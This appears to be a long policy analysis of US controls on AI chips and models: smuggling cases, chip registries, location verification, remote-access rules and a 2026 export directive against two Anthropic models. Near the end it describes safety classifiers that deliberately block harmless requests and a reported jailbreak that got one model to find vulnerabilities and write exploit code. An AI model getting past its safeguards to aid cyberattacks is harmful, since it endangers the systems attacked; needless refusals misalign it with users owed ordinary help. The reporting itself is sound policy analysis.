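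The case also involved Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned in November 2026 after news of an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), who had left Megaspeed in 2025. US authorities suspect her of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless. Ma (2026), in *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO*, reports that the board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November and said that his return "poses no national security risk". When he returned, the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general were still examining what Nvidia had known about diversion and what it had told its investors.

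The Megaspeed case shows the weakness of relying on sellers to vet buyers, whatever US investigators find. According to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, Nvidia said in December 2025 that an internal review had found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips. That may be correct, but Nvidia had earned billions of dollars from Megaspeed, and outsiders had no independent count of the chips to compare with Nvidia's.

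### BIS's enforcement budget

BIS is small for this job. Its budget was $191 million in 2025, and CNAS estimates that about $55 million of that was for enforcement. Smugglers probably made more than twice that in profit from three deals that journalists uncovered. The White House asked Congress to raise the total budget to $313 million for 2026. BIS is still short of staff, and CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) links the shortage to licensing delays as well.

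The government defends its enforcement by citing its record in court. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* quotes a tally of 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and a Commerce Department claim that penalties for all export violations are 18 times higher than under President Biden. These figures show that prosecutors are trying harder, but not how much smuggling continues, and a two-year case cannot bring the chips back. CNAS suggests paying whistleblowers a share of the fines, which would give BIS more leads without many more agents.

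### Registries and chain of custody

The simplest remedy is a registry that would give every AI chip an identity and record its owner and location from the factory until its destruction. The identity can be built into the chip rather than attached as a removable label. Nvidia builds secret cryptographic keys into the H100 during manufacture, and a chip can use such a key to prove its identity without revealing the key.

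Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a census could quickly cover most existing chips, because a few multinational companies hold the great majority in a limited number of large data centres. They expect the registry to be cheap to run. Ansari rates it as a near-term project that needs engineering but no new science. No government has yet built such a registry for AI chips, so these judgements are untested.

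A registry contains only what people report, so it also needs a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held each chip. CNAS proposes that BIS use its existing powers to make companies notify it of every export, re-export and change of ownership. If a chip turned up in Shenzhen, investigators could start with its last recorded holder. Sellers would also have to account for chips that fail. Aarne and Petrie propose sending these to a trusted facility for destruction, to keep owners from reporting working chips as scrap and selling them.

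As a chip changes hands, it tends to become less clear who is responsible for it. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it is resold. That body could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party.

Governments already monitor parts of the chip supply chain. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits to export or trans-ship advanced US AI chips. US officials have also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to Reuters and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a crate can lead agents to a smuggler's warehouse, but it stops being useful once someone unpacks the crate.

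Buyers have reason to dislike a registry, because a complete one would show rivals and intelligence agencies how much computing power each company and foreign ministry owns. Restricting access to the records or storing them with a third party would reduce this risk, but foreign governments would still have to trust whoever ran the registry.

### Random inspection

A registry makes inspections much more efficient, because inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose 5 per cent of the chips declared by a large data centre company are missing. An inspector picks one from the registry at random and asks to see it. The chance that it is there is 0.95. For 60 chips picked this way, the chance that all of them are there is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times:

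0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

The inspector therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. The size of the company hardly matters. Sixty checks work nearly as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000, although the number needed rises quickly when fewer chips are missing:

| Share of chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 37% | 7 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
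| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If Bloomberg's figures are right, the top row roughly matches Megaspeed's situation, with 50,000 of 136,000 chips (37 per cent) unaccounted for. An inspector with a list of the imported chips would probably have found at least one missing after asking for seven of them. The inspector would still not have known where the missing chips were, but the company would have had to account for specific serial numbers instead of disputing a total.

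Inspectors must draw their sample from the registry, because if they choose from the chips on the racks, they will never pick a missing one. They also need to check each chip's identity electronically, because a label or casing is easy to copy. The visit has to come at short notice. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill before Congress asks only for "periodic" audits, which would give a dishonest company time to prepare. The objection is sound, although officials could fix the problem when they write the detailed rules.

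Inspection needs less new technology than any other remedy, and Ansari classes it as ready for use today. But it takes a lot of labour and shows only which chips were there on the day of the visit. Agents also need the host country's consent, as they had from Singapore when they visited Megaspeed. BIS could not regularly visit thousands of sites on its present budget, so it would have to choose which ones to inspect.

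### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is in the place or country its owner claims. Satellite positioning works poorly for this because the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Most proposals instead estimate the chip's location from how long a message takes to travel to or from it.

A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the round-trip time. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the landmark.

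A landmark in Singapore could use response times to rule out mainland China and Hainan, both more than 1,900 kilometres away. This is harder in northern Vietnam because Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need a response in under a millisecond to confirm that a chip was on the Vietnamese side.

In real networks, a chip looks farther away than it is because signals travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and routers and the chip itself add delays. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. A slow reply might mean that the chip was smuggled or that the line is congested. No reply might mean that the chip is broken, in storage or deliberately offline. Timing alone cannot settle these cases, which is why CSET would combine a central system of timed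 signals with physical inspections.

Cheating is difficult as long as the key stays inside the chip, because relaying the message to a distant location only adds delay. But someone who extracted the key could load it into another device near the landmark. Ansari argues that governance hardware in general does not have to be tamper-proof if, as with nuclear safeguards, tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

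Estimates of the cost have become more cautious. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that supporters have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings, though it still expects the system to help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. The 2024 estimate looks too low if a working system has to include following up thousands of slow or missing replies.

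The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the method works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since largely settled the question by announcing, around the start of December, that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are so that the US government can audit them.

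Critics object that any new function in a chip gives hackers something new to attack. That risk depends on the design. Software that only sends a signed reply gives an attacker much less to exploit than software that can change how the chip works. Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, also objects that tracking would be costly for trusted US firms and do little to stop determined adversaries, and prefers stricter vetting of customers and resellers. Vetting is worthwhile, but it happens mostly before the sale, and the cloud companies that CNAS describes are real businesses that could pass it.

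Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the timing method doesn't reveal a chip's exact location or the data it is processing. CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, so that neither Nvidia nor the government controls them directly.

Foreign buyers' trust is harder to win. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether tracking would preserve global confidence in US technology. Even if the tracking method reveals very little, a foreign government has to trust US assurances about that, and the US might one day want to know more. An open design that outside experts could examine would help. Demand for trackable chips may also depend on the alternatives, because a buyer who cannot get equally good chips elsewhere will probably accept chips that report which country they are in.

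Even perfect location verification cannot establish who is using a chip, because a customer in China can use a chip in Malaysia over a network. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats the user's identity and the purpose of the work as separate things to verify. Verifying either one depends largely on data centres' checks on their customers.

### Chips that need permission to run

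All these checks leave a smuggled chip working. A more drastic remedy is a chip that stops, or becomes very slow, unless somebody regularly renews its authorisation. The chip would store a digital licence for a certain amount of computation and deduct from that allowance as it worked. When the allowance ran out, the owner would need a new licence signed with the regulator's key, and a chip that had disappeared from the registry would not get one.

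In one design that Ansari reviews, a chip whose licence expires drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. In another, engineers scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling an essential function, so that a thief would have to defeat a large number of them. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. The extra silicon would cost little, because 10,000 circuits would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

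The delay is the larger drawback. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the idea works commercially, but nobody has a working prototype that could resist a government with physical access to the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such a mechanism, and that it would take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have it. On that estimate, a project that began in 2026 would reach that point between about 2031 and 2034. The mechanism would never affect chips already smuggled into China.

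The security and trust objections are also much stronger here than for a timed signal. Anyone who stole the signing key could run smuggled chips without limit, and an attacker who blocked renewals could shut down hospitals or banks that relied on the chips. Even without an attack, a buyer would depend on the US government's willingness to keep renewing. Ansari expects many states to refuse an arrangement that lets one government switch off their computing.

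Supporters can partly answer this with Aarne and Petrie's distinction between a power to disable chips at will and fixed rules that apply equally to every owner. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that several governments could share control over changes to the rules. Two rival blocs could even each supply a security processor, and the chip would run only if both agreed. Sharing control might satisfy the owners, but it would enforce US export controls poorly, because other governments would have a say in whether a smuggled chip stops working.

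### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some of these checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks on exported AI chips, require manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion, and order a study of further safeguards.

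The bill leaves the choice of method to officials, who could accept timed signals, site audits or statements from the companies themselves. This flexibility makes sense for data centres that stay off the internet for security reasons. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, proposes audits for these. CSET also recommends starting with a choice of methods and settling on the best after a trial period. But a company's own statement is weak evidence when that company is under suspicion. The same defence stresses that the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a set area, so on-chip licensing is not part of it.

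In early December 2026 the Act was still not law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two other bills that would tighten limits on chip sales and chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law unless the White House gets it removed at the last moment. Leaders had made minimal changes to the three bills, and the final text was due within days.

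The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the final law keeps that deadline, mandatory checks may not begin until the end of 2027. Until then, tracking depends mainly on what Nvidia requires of its customers.

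## Renting computing power from data centres abroad

Companies barred from buying certain chips can still use them through remote access, which means running work on chips in someone else's data centre without owning or receiving them. For example, a developer in Beijing can rent part of a data centre in Malaysia, send its data and programs there over a network, and download the trained model. Controls on shipment don't cover this because the chips stay where they are licensed to be and none go to China.

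For years BIS treated such rentals as outside its rules, which cover goods, software and technology. It advised that a company renting out computing power sends none of these to its customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice, which lawyers cited widely for cloud computing in general.

Renting became more attractive after October 2023, when BIS stopped Chinese companies from buying AI chips through foreign subsidiaries. Many then turned to overseas data centres, especially in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, a change the National Law Review (2026) attributes largely to these rentals.

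### How much Chinese developers rent

IFP, a think tank that favours tighter controls, estimated in October 2026 that rented capacity abroad would make up about 24 per cent of China's computing power by the end of the year and 31 per cent by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of it was in South-East Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. These are the think tank's estimates, since nobody publishes the rental contracts. Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The two organisations' figures use different methods and dates, so they cannot simply be added, but they suggest that renting matters about as much as smuggling.

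The largest Chinese companies have a lasting presence in the region. Alibaba Cloud has six data centres in Malaysia. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, seems to depend on foreign data centres more than most. It rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers overseas providers, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The company reportedly expects that losing all overseas access would lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more, because capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might then be delayed until around mid-2027.

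Moonshot did not comment, but its behaviour fits the account. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that the company dropped a deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, worth $150 million, in the week the United States announced its new rule. Other developers have less to lose from the rule. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), thinks Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres than other developers, which train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware.

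### What section 744.24 controls

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations. (Because of an executive order, the rule uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".) The section is an end-use control and applies worldwide. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, and in practice most of them are Chinese.

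"Large" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the combined TPP of all the chips in question. BIS reviews applications case by case, and none of the usual licence exceptions apply.

The control still applies after a chip is delivered. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and rents them to a Chinese developer a year later. BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Thailand, although the chips haven't moved, and the owner or operator needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that sellers have to warn their customers about this requirement.

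### How much computing power 12 million TPP is

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Newer chips reach it sooner. The figures below are the National Law Review's:

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer buy chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million a year without a licence, more than twice the total for 758 H100s. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s draw only about one megawatt before cooling.

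No one could train a frontier model on 758 H100s. Training GPT-4 would take about 29 days on 20,000 H100s, but a little over two years on 758. If the compute used to train leading models has kept doubling every six months since GPT-4 appeared in 2023, a leading run in late 2026 takes more than 100 times as much as GPT-4 did, and finishing it in three months would require over 600,000 H100s.

Before the rule came out, Moonshot was discussing clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips with at least one European data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. If the chips were B200s, 8,000 of them would total 288 million TPP, or 24 times the threshold. Moonshot wanted the cluster mainly to run models for its users, and wanted additional capacity for training.

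BIS set the limit low partly because it also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, which takes fewer chips than training them. WilmerHale interpret the threshold as covering all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, so ten customers renting 80 H100s each would exceed it. A low limit means many licence applications for fairly ordinary contracts, and BIS is already short of staff. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies use the comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027, to challenge the threshold.

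### Linked sites and indirect customers

BIS counts "linked data centers" as one if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the connection is only digital. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's computing across several linked buildings. Morrison Foerster advises operators with many sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

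A Chinese developer might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and use them to run copies of a finished model, since the copies hardly need to communicate. A large training run is much harder to divide because the chips constantly exchange results, and connecting the sites closely enough would probably make them "linked". The threshold is therefore better at stopping large training runs than at limiting how widely a company can offer a model it already has.

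The control also applies to Chinese companies that do not rent computing power themselves. According to Holland & Knight, the computing power counts if the data centre's customer is from another country but trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or supplies models to one. Without this provision, a Chinese developer could hire a contractor in a third country to do the training.

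### Knowing who owns the customer

A chip seller's liability depends on what it knows, and in US export law "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. BIS expects the seller to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The aim, according to the National Law Review, is to catch companies that restructure or spin off a business to avoid the rule. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt first.

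This gives operators a strong reason to answer, because one that stays silent may find that nobody will sell it chips. But the questions about ownership go further than the licence requirement, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singaporean firm with a Chinese minority investor will have to explain its ownership even if it needs no licence. Holland & Knight think BIS may also be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include a person who controls a company without owning most of it.

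The checks still rely on the data centre's honesty, because only the operator's own records show whose program ran on a chip last month.

### Recommender systems and existing services

No licence is necessary if a data centre provides the computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content to users, but the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. Online shops and social media companies use such systems heavily, so the exemption could matter a great deal to Alibaba and ByteDance. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out that it does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. The same chips can do both kinds of work, and an operator may have little evidence beyond its customer's word of how they are being used.

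Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. BIS gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 in guidance issued on 1 December, according to VOA. An operator whose application is still pending on that date may have to cut off its customers. BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though lawyers assume it means the same 12 million TPP.

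### Five countries and the end of the Diffusion Framework

The rule separately requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of their purpose or number. To use the exemption for recipients headquartered in the US, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents, any further end users and the number of chips, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026).

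The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from them, downgrade their status under US export controls or put companies there on the Entity List. Import restrictions are an unusual tool for an export control agency, and the threat suggests the administration expects to need help from governments that gain from the business.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally ended, would have capped the number of chips in Malaysia, regardless of who used them. Section 744.24 sets no such cap but restricts how much of Malaysia's computing power Chinese companies can use.

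### Three customers under the rule

A US cloud company that wanted 10,000 H100s for a data centre in Malaysia would need no licence to receive them, because its headquarters are in the United States, and its supplier would only have to file monthly reports. But WilmerHale note that section 744.24 has no exception for data centres run by US companies. The company could rent 700 of the chips (11.1 million TPP) to Chinese customers and stay under the threshold, but it would need a licence to rent them 1,000 (15.8 million TPP).

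Since 2023, licence applications to sell chips to a Chinese-owned developer in Singapore have faced a presumption of denial. The developer can still rent chips, and the chip seller or data centre, not the developer, must apply for any licence required. If the developer wants to rent 5,000 H100s from a US cloud company, the cloud company has to apply. If it instead rents 600 of a small operator's 1,000 H100s, that is only 9.5 million TPP (total processing performance), but it is 60 per cent of the operator's capacity. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains that an older rule requires a licence whenever a Chinese company uses more than half.

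The developer could also try to rent chips in the United States. The National Law Review concludes that Section 744.24 does not cover computing power rented from a data centre on US soil, because the section applies to exports and transfers abroad. It is strange that a Chinese company might rent 5,000 H100s more easily in Virginia than in Johor, but American authorities can at least inspect a data centre in Virginia and demand its records.

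The third customer is a start-up in Kuala Lumpur with Malaysian owners. Its supplier now needs a licence to sell it even 100 H100s. If the start-up rents the chips instead, neither it nor the data centre needs a licence, though the operator will ask who owns the start-up. If the start-up trains a model for a Chinese client, or supplies one to it, the chips it uses count towards the operator's 12 million TPP, so a cautious operator may ban such work in the contract.

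The start-up's simplest option is to rent from a US cloud company, which, unlike its local competitors, can get chips into Malaysia without a licence. The rule therefore gives US cloud companies an advantage in all five countries.

### The dispute over legal authority

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones. WilmerHale doubts that the statute supports every part of the rule, because BIS now appears to regulate a service that one foreign company provides to another, after advising for years that its regulations did not cover such services.

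BIS had also campaigned for a new law, apparently because it thought it needed one. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend export controls to technology that foreign adversaries use through the cloud. Lawler told Congress that physical controls left China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by early December, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in January 2027.

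The control on new shipments looks the easiest to defend, since BIS has long attached conditions to the use of exported goods. The treatment of existing services looks weaker because, as WilmerHale point out, BIS does not identify which prohibition an operator would break by continuing without a licence after the 90 days. The stated penalty is "future export restrictions". That may be enough in practice, because a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips soon loses its customers.

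Since 2023, BIS rules have required a licence to export AI chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that this always included chips in a third country if a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning that it used more than half of the data centre's computing power. If BIS is right, a data centre that opened in Johor in 2024 with one large Chinese tenant may have been illegal from the start.

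The wording leaves some room for this reading. A summary from the time, Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), says the licensing requirement for foreign-made chips covers sales "to or for any company" with such headquarters. But it says the purpose is to stop Chinese firms from obtaining chips through subsidiaries and branches, and it does not mention rental. The agency's own advice on computing services and its support for the bill also count against this reading. The National Law Review treats the claim as a surprise to the industry, and Morrison Foerster call such assertions "contestable".

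Nvidia seems to have anticipated the risk. Before the rule came out, it had told data centres to rent no more than 49 per cent of their capacity to Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware. An operator that went above half must now either report itself for something it believed was lawful or hope that BIS never pursues the matter.

### Who wrote the rule

In its announcement, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had just criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly against Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that the Commerce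 Secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to protect relations with China.

The split matters because BIS has to run a system it did not design. "Case-by-case review" gives officials almost complete discretion, so they could approve most rentals or almost none under the same rule. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, a former Biden official, attributed the rule to the controversy around Nvidia's Jensen Huang. If that is right, enforcement may weaken as the controversy fades.

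### First reactions

Investors reacted first, and on 17 November MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies exposed to the data centre boom, each lost nearly 20 per cent of their market value. YTL Power, an Nvidia partner, lost almost 10 per cent. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit of investment related to data centres since 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that licensing problems could delay projects, reduce income from customers and lower the value of chips used as collateral. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in Asia already have spare capacity.

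Singapore's government said it was studying the details, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). It also opened talks with Washington about keeping legitimate companies supplied. Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026). If Malaysia agreed to share such records, they would help BIS check an operator's answers about its customers. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures" in response.

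Moonshot has been trying harder to rent computing power in Europe. Most European buyers still need no licence to import chips for local use, but section 744.24 applies there too. A data centre in Frankfurt that rented Moonshot 8,000 Blackwell chips would need the same permission as one in Johor.

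## Licensing access to the models themselves

A company that cannot buy or rent enough AI chips to train a model can still use one that somebody else has trained. It can obtain the weights and run its own copy, or pay to use the developer's service. A government that wants to control who uses a finished model therefore has to restrict access to the weights, the service or both.

Controls on a model's weights have to work the first time, because a developer cannot recall the weights once someone else has a copy. It can cut off a customer of its service at any time, but a popular service has hundreds of millions of users, far more than the few people who handle the weights, and the developer knows little about most of them.

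### The control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the only general US control on model weights. It added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and 20,000 H100s would take about 145 days to reach it.

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can calculate how much compute a model will need before training starts, but can't know then what the model will be able to do. However, the threshold becomes outdated quickly. If leading training runs now use more than 100 times as much compute as GPT-4 did, they use more than 20 times the threshold amount.

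Open-weight models were exempt because, as Reddie notes, nobody can contain a file once it is published. Oddly, this meant a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to a data centre in India but not to publish them for the whole world.

BIS never enforced the control, so there is no record of how well it would have worked. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Lawfare), Rozenshtein (2026) considers weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights does not apply to ordinary customers, who never receive the file, though it does apply to a developer's own foreign staff, who may include the researchers needed to fix a dangerous flaw.

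### The directive to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that look harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A "jailbreak" is a way of prompting a model that gets past such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class.

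At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

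For this purpose, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. The requirement therefore covered a French engineer at Anthropic's offices as well as a bank in Toronto. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Three days later, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions about the evidence, the legal basis and the criteria for lifting the requirement (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, but the directive ended before any court ruled.

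In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable until the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and was available to users worldwide again the next day.

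By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also stopped more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick's public explanation was that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

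### What prompted the directive

The best-supported trigger for the directive is a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic confirms that the directive came after the government learned of this report.

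The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that it enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models could match its results. It also said that withdrawing models on such grounds would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer.

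Anthropic later tested the claim about other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but its tests are specific enough for someone with the Amazon report to repeat. The government has published no technical evidence for its side.

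The evidence for other reported triggers is weaker. A single-source report attributed the directive partly to fears that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. According to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic says officials never raised this. AInauten's news digest *Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos* also mentions access by SK Telecom, a South Korean partner.

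Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress few further details in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, and that he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of risk. For the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards on Fable and found them extraordinarily strong. If both accounts are right, officials either had information from elsewhere or thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough.

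Hoefer distinguishes two tests a government could apply. Under the first, it would restrict a model only if the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Anthropic's results count heavily against the directive under that test. Under the second, it would restrict any model with a sensitive capability, regardless of what else is available. A serious argument for the second test is that waiting for proof of a new danger may mean acting after the capability has spread. It is also easier to administer, because officials do not need to know what every other model can do. But it would restrict nearly every frontier model, and Commerce restricted only two.

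### Nationality and named recipients

Developers can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but not their citizenship, so they can't use it to distinguish a German student in Boston from an American one. Many customers are companies that build the model into their own products, and the developer may see only the company's account, not the person typing. With months of notice, a developer could require identity documents, as banks do, but some users would leave and others would borrow an American's account.

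The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by naming organisations instead of sorting individuals. Because it covered each organisation's foreign employees, neither Anthropic nor the customer had to check anyone's nationality. BIS uses the same method for chips, both when it approves validated end users and in the list of approved recipients in the UAE.

Such a list suited Mythos 5, which already had few users. An earlier version had gone to about 150 vetted companies and government bodies in April, according to AInauten. The list would have been impractical for Fable 5, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If a government licenses only named recipients, most people will get either no access to the model or a version with stronger safeguards.

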